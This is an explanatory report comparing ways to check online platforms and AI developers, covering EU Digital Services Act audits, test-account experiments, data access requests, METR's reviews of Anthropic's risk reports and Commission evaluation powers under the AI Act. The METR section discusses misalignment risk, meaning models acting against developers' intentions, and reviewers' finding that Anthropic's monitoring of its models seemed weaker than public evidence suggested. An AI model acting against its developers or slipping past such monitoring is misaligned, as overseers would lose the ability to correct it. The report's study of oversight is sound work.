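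The Commission's rules for these audits allow more than that. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rules define a test to include measurements and experiments on algorithms, and that auditors must choose their samples without interference from the service. The rules also refer to a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would reasonably affect the auditor's findings. If an auditor tolerates mistakes in 5% of statements of reasons, a platform that gets 4% wrong can pass. A platform that files a million statements a day could then pass with 40,000 wrong each day, so anyone reading a positive opinion should look for the threshold.

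### Critical auditors and withheld conclusions

KPMG (2026), itself one of the main DSA auditors, compared the first two rounds of audits. Between 2024 and 2025, positive conclusions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, positive ones with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Yet according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 19 of the 21 services whose 2025 reports had come out received a negative overall opinion. Failing a single obligation can be enough to make the overall opinion negative.

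The fall in negative conclusions may overstate the improvement. KPMG's three shares add to 100% in both years, so they seem to exclude obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor gives no conclusion where the previous auditor gave a negative one, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X responded to a critical audit. In 2024 X's auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that X had failed to assess and reduce systemic risks properly. X had not adequately examined how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected those risks. It told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks, but did not produce it. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation and legal uncertainty. For the next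 round it hired a different firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. Those three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The group advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. In 2024 the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress gave no conclusion on systemic risk for this reason. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

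Albert's evidence does not prove that X changed auditors because of the criticism. The DSA allows such changes, and other EU audit rules sometimes require them. Critical auditors also do not always lose their clients. In the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). After the first negative finding, Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning.

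Not all the 2026 reports had come out when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December. Most companies now compare their measures for children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which gives auditors a clearer benchmark. The reports also cover generative AI more heavily. Google added the risks that people will use AI to think about suicide and will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A researcher applying for data on Google's AI Mode could cite Google's assessment to show that the company recognises these risks.

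Interpreting the companies' figures still requires outside evidence. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell how many AI-generated videos it had missed.

### How auditors examined recommender systems

Solarova and colleagues read the public 2024 audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all. They compared how the auditors checked the same obligations on each platform.

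| Question | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users' recommendation settings work? | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Can the platform recognise minors, so that it does not show them profile-based advertising? | Reported "reasonable accuracy", without figures | Accepted the age that users state | Left this unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
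| Can advertisers target people by sensitive traits, such as health? | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Relied on a contract that made the data controller responsible | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

EY used a stronger test for YouTube's recommendation settings than for Meta's. It determined that YouTube's settings influenced recommendations, but even here the public report does not show by how much. The advertising checks are also limited, because blocking the word "diabetes" does not stop an advertiser from reaching people with diabetes through their interest in glucose monitors.

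Meta's definition of age shows how an auditor can confirm compliance without testing much. If a 14-year-old tells Instagram that he is 19, Instagram can treat him as an adult and still meet the standard the auditor applied.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube's auditor gave positive ones on claims without published figures. KPMG's caution was reasonable, since an auditor who lacks evidence should not certify compliance. But if other auditors pass platforms on evidence that looks no better, a platform gains by hiring a less candid firm.

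The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so they may have missed better tests described in confidential annexes, and later rounds may have improved. The researchers also work on the kind of behavioural testing they recommend as a remedy. But Albert, who read all 19 first-round reports, found the auditors similarly cautious about systemic risk. Services have to assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies for deciding when an assessment is needed, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had one.

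### How test-account studies work

Test accounts can answer some of the questions that the auditors left open. The basic design is an experiment:

1. The researchers create accounts that differ in only one respect, such as stated age or the subject of the videos they watch. They assign devices and internet connections at random.
2. Each account follows the same script, with the same number of videos and the same viewing times.
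3. Several accounts in each group are identical, which shows how much feeds differ by chance.
4. Software records everything the service returns, along with the date and settings.
5. Someone who does not know which account saw a video labels its subject.
6. The researchers compare the groups, treating each account as one observation because videos from the same account resemble each other.

Designated services must offer at least one version of their feed that does not use profiling. Solarova and colleagues point out that auditors can confirm that this option exists, but not that it stops the service from using people's behaviour. To test this, a researcher could have 20 accounts watch football and 20 watch cooking for a week, then switch off personalisation on all of them and record the next 200 videos in each feed.

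If the option works, both groups should see about the same share of football. Suppose the football accounts average 9% and the cooking accounts 5%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points within each group. The standard error of the difference is 4 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 1.3 points, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The 4-point gap is therefore unlikely to be chance, and suggests that the service still uses the accounts' history.

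A researcher could repeat the test every month to see whether the option kept working all year, which KPMG could not establish for TikTok's settings. Auditors could run the same test, since the Commission's rules allow experiments.

Knowing an account's full history also makes it easy to spot false explanations. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study of the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented, the reason was "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that TikTok displays a reason would have missed this. Researchers would have struggled to tell whether the reason was true if they had studied a real user who had commented on hundreds of videos.

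Test accounts have also exposed gaps in Meta's research tool, and test queries have found unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews.

The method also has weaknesses. Small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result. Platforms may detect the accounts and treat them differently. The 34% figure does not measure how often real users see a false reason, because most of them behave differently from an account that never comments. A study can also become impossible to repeat. Some of the explanations the earlier researchers had studied were no longer available by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper.

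### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Claude is not a designated service, so Anthropic has no duty to commission an Article 37 audit of it. Anthropic instead publishes risk reports, in which it estimates how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

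METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed that estimate in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

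The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, people who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. An access request could not have corrected this, because evidence about how well a company monitors its models is mostly not data about the person asking.

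A second case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic wrote in its public report that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

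METR had access to the private report and extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Redactions are not always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies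 redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Her argument applies equally to DSA auditors and to vetted researchers who cannot share their data with reviewers.

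Critics also doubt METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

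Anthropic has since changed its terms for outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that six METR researchers will have company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

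These terms largely address the worry that Anthropic could suppress an embarrassing review, but not Gyges's point about authority, because METR is still there at Anthropic's invitation.

### The Commission's power under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the company's invitation. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Commission can evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying with the Act, if the information the company has supplied is not enough to judge this, or to investigate EU-wide risks from the most capable models.

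The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it.

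This power combines an auditor's depth of access with a regulator's authority, and the company being examined does not choose the evaluator. But the Commission decides when to use it. Researchers have no right to an evaluation, though they can send the Commission evidence that one is necessary. The Act also protects trade secrets and other confidential information that the Commission obtains, so the public may learn the outcome without seeing the evidence for it.

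An evaluation of a model may also miss problems in the product built on it. The same model can behave differently depending on the chatbot's instructions, memory and safety filters, and on what people ask. Donated conversations show the combined effect of these factors, but not how the model works internally.

### The methods side by side

| | Article 37 audit | Access request | Data donation | Vetted access | Test-account study |
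|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The service chooses and pays the auditor | The person asks independently, but the company prepares the answer | Researchers work independently, but the company prepares the files | A regulator approves the researchers, but the service supplies the data | The company has no role |
| Depth of access | Code, internal tests, documents and staff | One person's data and, for automated decisions, an explanation | Whatever the files contain | Internal data named in the request | What the service shows |
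| Ability to experiment | Yes, but the public reports describe few experiments | No | Little | No, but researchers can request the company's A/B test results | Yes |
| Coverage of real users | Potentially all | One person | Volunteers | Potentially all EU users | None |
| Repeatability | Another auditor can repeat it, but outsiders cannot | The person can ask again | Other researchers can recruit new donors | Only another approved team can repeat it | Anyone can repeat it until the service changes |
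| Cost | High, paid by the service | Usually free, unless it leads to a lawsuit | Moderate, mostly for recruitment and payments | High, for staff and security | Low to moderate |
| Speed | Once a year | One to three months, or years after a refusal | Weeks to months | At least several months; no approvals by mid-September 2026 | Days to weeks |
| Power to compel change | The service must respond to recommendations, and the Commission can fine it | An authority or court can order an answer | None directly | None directly | None directly |

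FTI's work at X is a good argument for audits. FTI could ask for the assessment of data-related risks that X claimed to have, and report that X had not produced it. An outside researcher might not have known about the claim. Auditors can also read the code that sets a moderation threshold and ask the engineers who changed it why they did so, which a researcher could not learn from even a perfect set of moderation records.

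X could replace its auditor, FTI, but Uber could not replace the 258 drivers whose files revealed how their pay had changed, which is a good argument for data access. People who use data rights also choose their own questions and can usually publish their findings without the company's approval, though they often depend on files that the company prepared.

Finding out what a company knew, or whether it has a procedure, therefore requires an audit or some other inside access. Test accounts or users' own records are a better starting point for learning how the system treats people, because the 2024 auditors often checked that a control existed without measuring what it did. If the two kinds of evidence conflict, evidence from closer to the event usually deserves more weight. For example, a user's screen recording is better evidence of what appeared in her feed than a manager's description of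 the recommender system, though the description is better evidence of why it appeared.

### Using audits and data access to check each other

METR's review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, shows how outside evidence can change the assessment of a company's own account. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

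Outsiders can also use access requests to test an auditor's conclusion. EY reported that YouTube distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy". A researcher could recruit 100 people aged 16 or 17, confirm their ages, and help them file access requests for the age group YouTube had inferred for each of them.

If YouTube had classed 18 of the 100 teenagers as adults, the error rate would be 18%, with a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. Teenagers who lie about their age may be less willing to take part, so the real rate could be higher. The researcher could ask the Commission to find out what error rate EY had considered reasonable. The next auditor could run the same check on a larger sample and see whether the misclassified teenagers had received personalised advertising.

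An auditor can also check data that a company gives to researchers. Compact expects the audits for 2025–26 to examine compliance with the detailed rules on vetted access. Suppose OpenAI tells the researcher studying people in distress that its software flagged 40,000 conversations in her eight weeks, and she publishes that total. An auditor could count the flags in the software's log and, if there are 46,000, examine the other 6,000. They may be conversations that users deleted, which she had asked OpenAI to count separately. If instead they are mostly the conversations with the highest risk scores, her sample left out the worst cases, and her estimate of harmful replies is too low.

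This check would come late. The first 19 services took on their duties in August 2023, and their audit reports came out about 15 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first report would appear around April 2028, a year after the last of the researcher's data. OpenAI may have deleted the log by then, so she should ask the coordinator to require OpenAI to keep the log, the query it ran and a copy of what it delivered.

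The auditor might also decline to reach a conclusion if the Commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI's data access in the meantime. The researcher could then take the discrepancy to the Commission, which has its own powers under the DSA to demand the records and inspect the company.
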